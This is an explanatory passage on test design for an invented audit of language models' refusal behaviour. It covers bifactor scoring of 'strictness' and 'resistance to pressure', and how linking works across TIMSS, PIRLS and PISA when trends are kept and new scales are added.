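A bifactor model would give each language model one score for a general trait, strictness, and another for a specific trait, resistance to pressure. In this audit, most of the evidence for the specific trait comes from K, so the estimates would depend heavily on seven related models. The general trait could also change its meaning when the next probe is added.

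Keeping the old battery preserves the trend, but only for the behaviour the old items measure. The school surveys TIMSS and PIRLS keep some items and replace others. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, each assessment shares 60% of its items with the next. This maintains a stable link and leaves room for new material.

A new scale makes sense when the old items no longer distinguish between current models, or when the team wants to measure something different. However, some earlier scores will no longer be comparable with new ones. PISA has tested science since 2000, but its 2018 science scores are comparable only with those from 2006 onwards, because 2006 was the first year science was the survey's main subject.

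In the invented audit, the team's best choice is to report two scores. The single-message items still work, so one score can use them to continue the old trend, and the other can measure resistance to pressure. The team should also attach a warning to K's published estimates that they overstate how strictly those models refuse when a user insists.
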